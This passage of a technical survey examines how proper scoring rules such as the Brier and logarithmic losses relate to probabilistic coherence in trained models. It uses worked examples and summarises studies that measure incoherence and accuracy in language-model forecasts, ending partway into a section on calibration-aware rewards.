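A model with a low excess loss can be only slightly incoherent, but a coherent model can still have a high excess loss. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the listed answers gets a high coherence score in *JevBench* (2026), although it is no more accurate than chance.

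The calculations that follow use invented events to show what a loss rewards. They are illustrations and do not measure any deployed model.

### How little a small inconsistency costs

Because the Brier cost of incoherence grows with the square of the gap, it is very small when the reports are nearly coherent.

| Reports for an event and its negation | Sum | Summed Brier loss caused by incoherence |
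|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.51 and 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |

Whether a difference of 0.0002 in loss is detectable during training depends on how the questions are arranged. Suppose the true probability is one half. If the loss scores both questions on the same example, reports of 0.51 and 0.51 lose exactly 0.0002 more than reports of 0.5 and 0.5 whatever the outcome, because the gain on one question nearly offsets the extra loss on the other. If the questions appear on separate examples, a report of 0.51 loses about 0.01 more or less than a report of 0.5 on each example, depending on the outcome. The average difference would then be as large as its standard error only after about 5,000 examples of each question.

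An engineer can't compute the excess loss directly because nobody knows the true probabilities. But *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that the unpredictability of the outcomes adds the same amount to every model's expected Brier score. The difference between two models' scores on the same examples therefore estimates the difference between their excess losses. One could use this to compare a model with a version whose reports have been replaced by their projections.

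The logarithmic score penalises some small errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true probability is 0.5, a report of 0.51 has an excess loss of 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.0002 under the logarithmic score. If the true probability is 0.01 and the report is 0.02, the excess loss is again 0.0001 under the Brier score but 0.003 under the logarithmic score. Correcting a rare event's report when it is inconsistent with the report for the negation therefore reduces the logarithmic loss more than the Brier loss. Near one half, both scores penalise small inconsistencies very little.

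### Reports that improve by becoming incoherent

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and an untrained model reports 0.5 for both the event and its negation. Its excess Brier loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. After some training, it reports 0.8 and 0.3, and its excess loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Training has lowered the loss by 0.17 while making the reports incoherent.

The excess loss here has two parts, the squared distance from the true probabilities to the projection and the squared distance from the projection to the reports. The two parts add up exactly because the coherent pairs lie on a straight line. At the start, the first part is 0.18 and the second is 0. For the later reports, the projection is 0.75 and 0.25, and each part is 0.005. Training lowers the total, but the second part can still rise if the first falls by more.

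Training unequally on an event and its negation is enough to produce this path. Suppose each round of training on a question removes two thirds of the error in its report. After nine rounds on the event and one on its negation, reports that both began at 0.5 have reached 0.80 and 0.30. With equal numbers of rounds, the two errors would have shrunk at the same rate and the reports would have summed to 1 throughout.

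More training would also correct the probability reported for the negation, but engineers stop at some point, and their reason may be unrelated to a proper score. *Beveridge* (2026) describes a model that answers questions with probabilities and learns from the logarithmic loss on each question's own label. Its developers released the version with the highest validation accuracy, measured as the share of questions answered correctly. This measure would not distinguish reports of 0.8 and 0.3 for a claim and its negation from reports of 0.8 and 0.2.

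### A model that cannot tell a question from its negation

A model may also be unable to reach the true probabilities however long it trains. Take a model that overlooks the word "not", so that it must give the same report x for an event and for its negation. The event again has a probability of 0.8, and nine tenths of the training examples ask about the event itself. The average excess Brier loss per example is

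0.9 × (x − 0.8)² + 0.1 × (x − 0.2)²

which is smallest at x = 0.74. The model reports 0.74 for both questions, and the reports sum to 1.48. The answer would be the same under any strictly proper loss, because 74 per cent of the examples that look alike to the model have the label "yes". The model is even calibrated over the training examples taken together.

The domination theorem still applies to these reports. With the two questions weighted nine to one, as in training, the coherent reports 0.692 and 0.308 have a loss about 0.021 lower, whether or not the event occurs. But this model must give both questions the same number, so its only coherent reports are 0.5 and 0.5, which would raise its average excess loss from 0.032 to 0.09. Under this restriction, minimising a strictly proper loss makes the model incoherent, and forcing it to be coherent would make it less accurate.

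The theorem allows any set of reports as the rival. A trained model can produce only the reports that its architecture and inputs allow, and the coherent rival may not be among them. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate a simple case of this limit for linear models that receive their inputs only through a fixed representation, a summary chosen before training. More examples do not reduce the error caused by what the summary leaves out. They also tested a small language model on predicting whether credit card complaints ended in monetary relief. Its Brier score was 0.0027 lower when training could adapt its internal representation than when the representation was frozen.

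A limited model does not have to be incoherent. If the two questions were equally common, the model that overlooks "not" would report 0.5 for both. The incoherence comes from the limitation together with the unequal frequencies, and a larger model might overcome the limitation.

### Questions that the loss never compares

A loss contains no term for a question that never appears in training. If a model learns only from "Will it rain?", the loss does not depend on what the model would report for "Will it stay dry?". The model might still answer the second question consistently with the first, because both answers depend on shared parameters, but that consistency would come from generalisation rather than from the loss. Some training schemes deliberately leave related questions without outcome labels. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), for example, includes synthetic related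 questions in the consistency and proximity terms of its objective but not in the Brier term.

Even when both questions have labels, they may appear in different contexts. If the training examples for "Will it rain?" include a barometer reading and those for "Will it stay dry?" do not, a model can learn the calibrated but incoherent reports from the earlier barometer example. If a user later supplies the reading with both questions, the model has to answer "Will it stay dry?" in a context where the loss never scored that answer.

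The reports in that example are coherent on average, and Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that calibrated reports always are. So if a model's reports for events and their negations sum to 1.2 on average, at least one of the two sets of reports is miscalibrated.

This distinction matters because training removes some errors more easily than others. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain calibration as the absence of "easy wins". If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, lowering its confidence in those cases reduces the loss. They argue that a model trained to minimise the logarithmic loss should already have made such corrections if they are easy to learn.

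The same reasoning covers an average sum of 1.2, as long as the loss scores both questions against outcomes. If each series is too high by 0.1 on average, subtracting 0.1 from every report lowers the summed Brier loss by 0.02, and the model can do this without information about the other question. No such adjustment helps in the barometer example, because each series is already calibrated by itself. There, the model would have to answer the question about the negation using what it would have reported for the event. How easy this is to learn depends on how the model stores the information. There is therefore more reason to expect training to remove a constant bias than to make the answers agree on each input.

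### Softmax and sigmoid outputs

Some of the coherence of a model's reports comes from its last layer and owes nothing to the loss. A classifier that must choose among several exclusive classes usually ends in a softmax. The model computes a number sᵢ for each class, and the softmax converts these numbers into reports:

report for class i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The reports are positive and sum to 1 whatever the numbers are. This matters because the usual loss for such a classifier is the logarithmic score that depends only on the report for the actual class. Without normalisation, incoherent reports could lower this loss, as reports of 0.6 and 0.6 did for the coin.

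With sigmoid outputs, the model converts each number separately into a report 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)). This suits labels that can occur together, such as "dog" and "tree" for a photograph. Engineers then normally use the additive logarithmic loss, which is strictly proper over all reports, so the bound on excess loss applies. But the architecture allows a model to report 0.95 for "dog" and 0.55 for "animal", so coherence depends on how close training comes to the optimum.

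A softmax guarantees coherence only within one list of classes. A model might give 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" for both "Will it rain?" and "Will it stay dry?" The probabilities within each answer sum to 1, but the two "yes" probabilities, for rain and for no rain, sum to 1.2.

The same problem arises when a user divides an option into parts. Suppose a model gives heavy rain a weight exp(s) of 1, light rain a weight of 1 and a dry day a weight of 2. The probability of rain is then 2/4, or one half. If the list is instead "rain" and "dry", and the model gives "rain" a weight of 1 and "dry" a weight of 2, the probability of rain falls to one third. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that when each option's weight is independent of the other options on the list, the two answers agree if and only if the weight of the combined option is the sum of the weights of its parts. Here, "rain" would need a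 weight of 2. A softmax does not impose that condition. A program could avoid the problem by always asking for the three-way list and adding the two rain probabilities.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured the discrepancy on 10,000 of the credit card complaints. They asked for the probability of monetary relief from a list of two options and from a list of three, which divided "no monetary relief" into non-monetary relief and an explanation. Qwen3-30B, a language model they had not trained for the task, gave monetary relief an average probability of 0.31 with two options and 0.51 with three. Its two answers differed by 17.5 decibans on average, a factor of about 56 in the odds. They also trained two small models on both kinds of list, drawn at random. The difference between each model's two answers was only 0.20 decibans for one and 0.69 for the other, or a change in the odds of about 5 and 17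 per cent.

The small models have no built-in rule that makes the lists agree, so this result is what one would expect in the favourable case, where related questions all receive consistent targets. The evidence is limited, however, because each model was trained only once and tested on the same kinds of list it was trained on.

### Scores for imprecise forecasts

A badly chosen loss can train even an unrestricted model to give incoherent reports. As with the three horses considered earlier, a model with sigmoid outputs that minimises absolute error learns to report 0 for each of three equally likely classes. Choosing a loss is harder when forecasts are imprecise, giving a range, such as a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, instead of a single number. Konek and Levinstein (2022), in *IP Scoring Rules*, list training neural-network classifiers as one use for scores of such forecasts. They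 warn that picking a few scores merely because they look intuitive could lead forecasters to report incoherent forecasts and classifiers to learn incoherent models.

Their own scores represent a forecast by the gambles that the forecaster would accept. For example, one gamble might pay 1 on heads and cost 1 on tails, and a second might do the reverse. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.55 accepts the first and declines the second. Someone who gives heads a range of 0.4 to 0.7 declines both, because each has a negative expected payoff at one end of the range.

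Once the coin has landed, a forecaster may have made either of two errors, accepting a gamble that lost or declining one that would have paid. In the simplest version of the score, the penalty is λ times the loss for the first error and γ times the missed gain for the second, where λ ≥ γ. The total score averages these penalties over all possible gambles. The penalties for the two gambles above are as follows.

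| Forecast for heads | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | λ + γ |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | γ | γ |

The range is penalized whichever way the coin lands, but it avoids the larger penalty on tails. Konek and Levinstein prove a counterpart of the domination theorem for these scores: if no small change to a forecast would improve its score in every outcome, the forecast is coherent. Coherence in this setting requires, among other things, that the forecaster accept any sum of gambles she accepts individually and accept no gamble that loses in every outcome. A classifier at the unrestricted optimum of such a score would therefore be coherent. Their warning is based on this theory, not on experiments with classifiers, but the example of absolute error shows that it is reasonable.

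### Targets that are not outcomes

Engineers often train a small model (the student) to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The loss may still be strictly proper, but it compares the student's reports with the teacher's rather than with what happened. If the teacher reports 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, a student that copies these numbers has no excess loss against the teacher. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would raise the student's squared error by 0.02, so the loss penalises it for becoming coherent.

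Sudjianto and Burakov show that a student also inherits the teacher's other errors, and that more training examples don't remove them. Their teacher was a statistical model fitted to older complaints. They calculated the cost of using each model's forecasts to decide which complaints to escalate, counting missed cases and unnecessary reviews. The cost per 1,000 complaints was 90.0 units for the teacher, 89.6 for a student trained on the teacher's probabilities, and 82.7 for a student of the same design trained on outcomes.

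A less obvious source of incoherent labels can be a difference in strictness between annotators. If one group answers "Is this claim supported?" and a stricter or more lenient group answers "Is this claim unsupported?", the share of "yes" answers may be 0.7 for the first question and 0.6 for the second. A model that predicts both groups perfectly reports 0.7 and 0.6 and has no excess loss, because the labels for the two questions do not come from a single distribution.

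### Three probabilities from a language model

Language models begin their training on a target of this kind. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During pre-training, its loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole string. Because a softmax makes the probabilities sum to one at every step, the model's reports about how a given text will continue are coherent.

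The probability of a string can differ from the probability of what the string means. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. A model gives these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 after one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 after an equivalent prompt. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning stays at 0.60. Dixon adds that this total still describes language, so it may need correction against known cases before it can serve as the probability that the patient needs urgent care. In the example, the corrected figure is 0.51.

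The usual loss does not group phrases by meaning. If the next word in the text is "placed" and the model assigns probability 0.3 to each of "placed" and "attached", the loss counts only the probability of "placed" and equals 1.20. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) proposes a loss that first adds up the probabilities of contextual synonyms, which would lower the loss in this example to 0.51. Nakkiran and colleagues find that the usual loss can still produce calibration over meanings. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Their explanation is that a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict the meaning of its answer before it starts to write.

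To get a probability for a proposition, one has to define it from the token probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask the model whether the proposition p is the case. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing, and define the model's credence as

credence in p = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

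If the model assigns probability 0.45 to agreement, 0.15 to disagreement and the rest to other replies, such as refusals, its credence is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Its credence in the negation comes from a separate question, and the definition doesn't require the two credences to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues omit this requirement because they regard it as a norm for rational believers, not as part of what a credence is.

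They argue that we have no general reason to expect a pre-trained model to satisfy the requirement. The text it learns from contradicts itself, and a model that reproduces the text well may have a credence above one half in both a claim and its negation. The annotator example shows how this can happen at the optimum. If writers answer "yes" to one form of a question 70 per cent of the time and to the opposite form 60 per cent of the time, next-token training rewards a model for reproducing both frequencies. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a controlled test in which the false answers in the training text followed a consistent rule of their own. The model preferred the false answers in 72 per cent of comparisons when they made up 60 per cent of the text, and in 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent.

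Hofweber and colleagues think that when further training rewards truthful answers, the model's states come to aim at truth, so the accuracy argument for coherence applies to them. This may show that the model ought to be coherent, but not that the training makes it so, because a reward for truthful answers need not be a proper score. Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct "yes" or "no" and 0 for a wrong one. If the event has a probability of 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by always answering "yes", so its credence as defined above rises to 1. If it also learns to answer "no" to the opposite question, its credences are coherent, but their summed expected Brier loss is 0.32 higher than that of 0.6 and 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its answers, systematically damaged calibration over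 meanings.

The third kind of probability is a figure that the model writes, such as "70%". Suppose a training document says "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow." The pre-training loss at that figure depends on how much probability the model gave to the token "70", not on whether it rained or how close the model's preferred figure was. Probability placed on "69" counts as a miss, just as probability placed on "5" does. A model can minimise this loss by learning how often writers use each figure in each context, including any habit of overstating both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

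Different methods of reading a probability from the same model can therefore disagree. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when they came from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them as numbers. Neither figure directly shows how well the model minimised its pre-training loss, because that loss never compared the two answers. A written probability is scored against the event only if a later stage of training compares it with the outcome, for instance by using the Brier score as a reward.

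## How incoherent language models are, and whether accuracy brings coherence

Researchers can measure the coherence of a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. They ask logically related questions in separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another, and check whether the answers are consistent. Several studies have also scored the same models for accuracy, which lets us check whether more accurate models are also more coherent.

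### Errors like those of people

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics. For each pair, A and B, they asked for the probability of A, of B, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for coherent reports, such as these two:

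- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B)

Human answers usually bring the first sum close to zero but make the second positive, and the models showed the same pattern. The deviation grew with the surplus of plus signs over minus signs. One explanation is that every answer is pulled towards one half. In a model of human judgment that Zhu and Griffiths favour, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior of strength β. If her underlying probability is θ, her average report is

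N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A and 0.7 for A or B become 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the second sum is 0.10. In the first sum, the pulls toward 0.5 cancel because two terms are positive and two are negative. The probabilities of an event and its negation also still sum to 1, since 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.26 and 0.74. Checking only negations would miss this kind of incoherence.

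In both families the larger model deviated less, but no model was coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that next-word training might produce the pattern. Their data cannot test this, because all four models were trained that way. The models are also several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

### Arbitrage with a logarithmic score

A deviation of 0.1 in one of these sums is hard to compare with a deviation of 0.1 in another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring rule to put all kinds of incoherence on one scale. It treats a forecaster's reports as the opening prices of an imaginary market. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p receives ln p − ln f if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it does not. This payment is the amount by which p improves on f under the logarithmic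 score. The measure of incoherence is the largest total payment the trader can guarantee.

For ordinary, unconditional events with reports strictly between 0 and 1, this guaranteed payment equals D(π, f), the divergence between the reports f and their coherent projection π under the additive logarithmic score. By the projection inequality, a trader who moves the prices to π earns at least D(π, f) in every outcome. No other prices guarantee more, because under a probability distribution over outcomes that yields π, moving to π earns D(π, f) on average, moving to any other prices earns less on average, and a guaranteed payment can't exceed the average payment. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the same divergence to measure incoherence under any continuous, strictly proper score. The arbitrage measure therefore gives the part of a forecaster's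 excess loss that we can detect without knowing the outcomes.

For a report x on an event and a report y on its negation, the measure is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

Reports of 0.5 and 0.6, which miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, give about 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Reports of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount but give 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

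They applied ten checks, covering negation, paraphrase, "and", "or" and conditional questions. In one check, the report for P multiplied by the report for "Q, if P" should equal the report for "P and Q". The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all resolved in mid-2024, after the training data of the tested models ended. A language model wrote the related questions, and another call to a language model rejected those with faulty logic. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step.

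The more coherent forecasters tended to have lower Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little indication of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering one half, because including them would have inflated the correlation. Several of the remaining forecasters used the same underlying model, so they aren't fully independent cases. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a forecaster's reports to remove some of the arbitrage, but its accuracy did not improve.

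### Fifteen models and one day of stock returns

A check on two or three reports can miss an inconsistency that appears only across a longer list. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the logical relations in a list at once. They show a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, divided by their standard deviation, and ask about the next day's return. Cut points at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model receives one question per session and answers to four decimal places. The sample has 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025.

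Their measure, arbitrage profit, comes from a different imaginary bettor, who buys or sells tickets at the reported probabilities. Write pᵢ for the report on event i and yᵢ for its truth value. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, with a negative stake for a sale, and the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. A linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear limits, finds

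the maximum over stakes of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)

In one particularly incoherent case, the model reported 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two reports sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third report. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payments on the tickets cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps 0.0111.

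The same number measures how far the reports are from coherence. Raising the two narrow reports by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them agree, and no set of smaller changes would. In general, arbitrage profit equals the smallest δ for which some coherent set of reports differs from the actual ones by at most δ on every event. The profit can't be larger because the stakes add up to no more than 1, so the bettor's average profit under the probabilities behind that coherent set is at most δ. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets reaches this limit.

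Andrews and Sarkar found a mean profit of 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The profits for the other 13 models fell between these. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

Accuracy varied much less, with the models' mean Brier scores running from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Yet the rankings by profit and by Brier score almost agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit at the 95 per cent level, but only 32 by Brier score.

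The spreads differ partly because arbitrage profit is proportional to the gap between the reports and coherence, while the Brier loss from incoherence grows with the square of that gap. With 14 events and a profit of ℓ, the guaranteed reduction in Brier loss from replacing the reports with their coherent projection is between ℓ²/14 and ℓ² per event. If every stock-day had the average profit, this reduction would be at most 0.000004 for GPT-OSS-120B and between 0.003 and 0.040 for Mistral Small 3.2. Incoherence could therefore explain a noticeable part of Mistral's inaccuracy, but almost none of the differences in accuracy among the most coherent models.

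The correlation may also partly reflect memorization, because several of the models were trained on data that extends past the end of 2025 and may have memorized some of the returns. A model that had memorized every outcome would be accurate and coherent without any skill at forecasting. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the sample begins, so it could not have memorized the returns. It was more coherent than 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer and more capable models were not always more coherent.

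### How the question changes the answer

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes a single model more or less coherent. Adding questions that link two stocks, such as "Will A fall in this range and B in that one?", raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so they also compared lists of equal length, each with the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In the "linked" lists, the joint events split one of the four ranges into parts, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" lists, the joint events belonged to different ranges, so no such sum applied. The linked lists had a higher profit by 0.0010, and by 0.0021 when the joint events linked two days instead of two stocks, so the model is less coherent where logic constrains its answers more tightly.

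Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, for instance that she had drunk coffee that morning, that her phone battery was at 70 per cent, or that she felt optimistic. Most of the notes increased the profit significantly, and the largest increases came from the note about optimism and one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. A small influence on each answer is enough to do this. If a note moves every report one tenth of the way towards 0.7, the reports for an event and its negation sum to 1.04 instead of 1, and this pair alone gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, ten times the model's usual figure.

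Relevant information did not always help. When the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, the profit fell. Instructing the model to count these frequencies itself and then apply judgment raised the profit sharply. Including a recent headline about the company also raised it.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Averaging the five answers before calculating the profit reduced the profit only modestly, but asking about all 14 events in one session reduced it to roughly what rounding would produce. The model can therefore give coherent answers when asked about the events together, but not when asked about each one separately. Most users ask questions one at a time, so the higher profit from separate questions is the relevant figure for them.

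The method also works when nobody can yet measure accuracy. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the mean profit for questions about the next day.

### Reasoning through an unknown cause

The events in the stock study are explicit ranges of a single number. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests a relation that requires the model to infer something the text doesn't state. Under the law of total probability, the probability of an event X is an average over the possible states z of some unknown factor:

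P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. The model sees how often some of them were right in the past. One source is a gazette, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asks for each of these numbers in a separate call and compares the model's direct answer for the probability of closure with the answer implied by its other reports. He calls the gap between them the residual and measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a model gave the three component probabilities correctly but answered 0.35 directly, its residual would be 0.20.

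A large residual may only mean that the model's answers change with the wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. A residual of 0.3 every time means the model's judgments conflict, while residuals of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 mean they agree on average but are unstable. He estimated the wording noise from the variation among the three residuals, then subtracted its expected contribution from the square of their average. The square root of what remains, averaged over items, is the persistent part of the residual.

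| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
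| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean gap is less than two percentage points. None of the seven models had the training against such inconsistencies that the research organisation LawZero has proposed, so this degree of coherence arose without it. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but averaging over wordings removes most of GLM's and not most of Gemini's. The persistent part can exceed the mean residual, as it does for DeepSeek, because it gives extra weight to a few large discrepancies. The intervals are wide because there are only 83 comparisons per model.

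Simple checks would have missed most of this incoherence. Each model's probabilities for the states of the unknown factor typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. In the invented news and fault-diagnosis items that stated every number, the average residual was at most 0.055 for any model. Residuals were largest in items where the model had to interpret words such as "usually" and link several claims, ranging from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

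Potash knew the correct answers, so he could compare incoherence with error item by item. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. He points out that part of this is mechanical, because if the direct and implied answers are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the gap would still have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct error. This figure is only a rough benchmark, because the real errors may not have this form, but it lies inside the 95 per cent intervals for four of the seven models. The residual is useful as a warning that something is wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that a model's accuracy and coherence have a common source.

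The warning also doesn't show which answer is faulty. When the residual was large, the answer implied by the parts was usually better for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually better for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

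### A model trained to give calibrated probabilities

Most of these models produce text, but Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, returns a probability. TypeSafe says it used reinforcement learning to train Jev for calibrated decisions. Li and colleagues, who work at Northeastern University in Shenyang and not at TypeSafe, compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on 160 passages. Each passage had three mutually exclusive labels, such as whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per passage which of the three labels was right.

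The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. That is about half the discrepancy of Qwen's written probabilities and less than a quarter of that of its first-token probabilities. Jev's answers vary slightly when the same question is repeated, but that alone would produce a discrepancy of only 0.013. A confident model can look coherent because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave little room for discrepancies. Li and colleagues therefore compared cases where Jev and Qwen's first-token reading gave a label similar probabilities. Jev's discrepancy was still smaller, at 0.028 against 0.257 for Qwen. Jev was also somewhat more accurate. Its most probable label matched the reference label in 64 per cent of passages, against 56 per cent for Qwen.

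Jev's probabilities were consistently too high, however. Asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 passages. Its average report for a single label was 0.380, although exactly one label in three applies. Subtracting 0.047 from every such report would lower the average Brier loss by about 0.002. Training on a proper score should remove a constant bias like this one if the training includes questions of this form. TypeSafe has not published its data or its loss, so the bias may come from either. For the same reason, nobody outside the company can attribute Jev's better performance on negations to its training for calibration. Jev may also differ from Qwen in size, design and data.

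### Why accurate models might be more coherent

In every study that compares several models, the more accurate models tend to be more coherent. In Potash's results, ranking the seven models by mean residual gives a similar order to ranking them by error, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. One reason is that a model's excess loss limits how incoherent its reports can be.

In the stock study, this limit is far too loose to explain the results. The excess Brier loss summed over the 14 events must be at least the square of the arbitrage profit, so an excess loss of only 0.001 per event would still allow a profit of 0.12. For the limit to guarantee a profit as low as GPT-OSS-120B's 0.002, the excess loss would have to be below 0.0000003 per event, and nobody forecasts stock returns that well. Something other than accuracy must keep the model's answers coherent. It may work out each answer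 from the same 60 returns by roughly the same method, which would make the answers agree with each other even if the method were poor.

General ability could then produce the correlation across models. A model that follows calculations reliably will tend to forecast better and contradict itself less, whatever loss its developer used. Potash's comparison of DeepSeek and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that similarly accurate models can still differ in coherence. Their errors against the truth are 0.37 and 0.38, but their estimated persistent incoherence is 0.27 for DeepSeek and zero for Opus. The intervals for these estimates overlap, however. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but Gemini's error is nearly twice as large.

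Coherent reports can also be wildly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar remark that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent.

None of these studies varies the training loss while keeping the model and its data the same. They compare finished models that differ in many respects, and developers rarely disclose how they trained them. The results fit both the view that proper scoring gradually removes incoherence and the view that coherence comes from better reasoning, independently of the score. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train copies of one model on the same outcomes with different losses, then ask each copy the same related questions in separate sessions.

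## Whether to train for coherence directly

A developer who wants coherent reports from a language model has two options. One is to score the reports against outcomes with a proper score and expect coherence to follow, since incoherent reports incur an avoidable loss. The other is to add a coherence term to the training objective. This term penalises disagreement among related reports without using outcomes. Researchers have tried both, but only on small language models.

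### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually pays a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward (for which, unlike a loss, higher is better) is

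reward = c − (q − c)²

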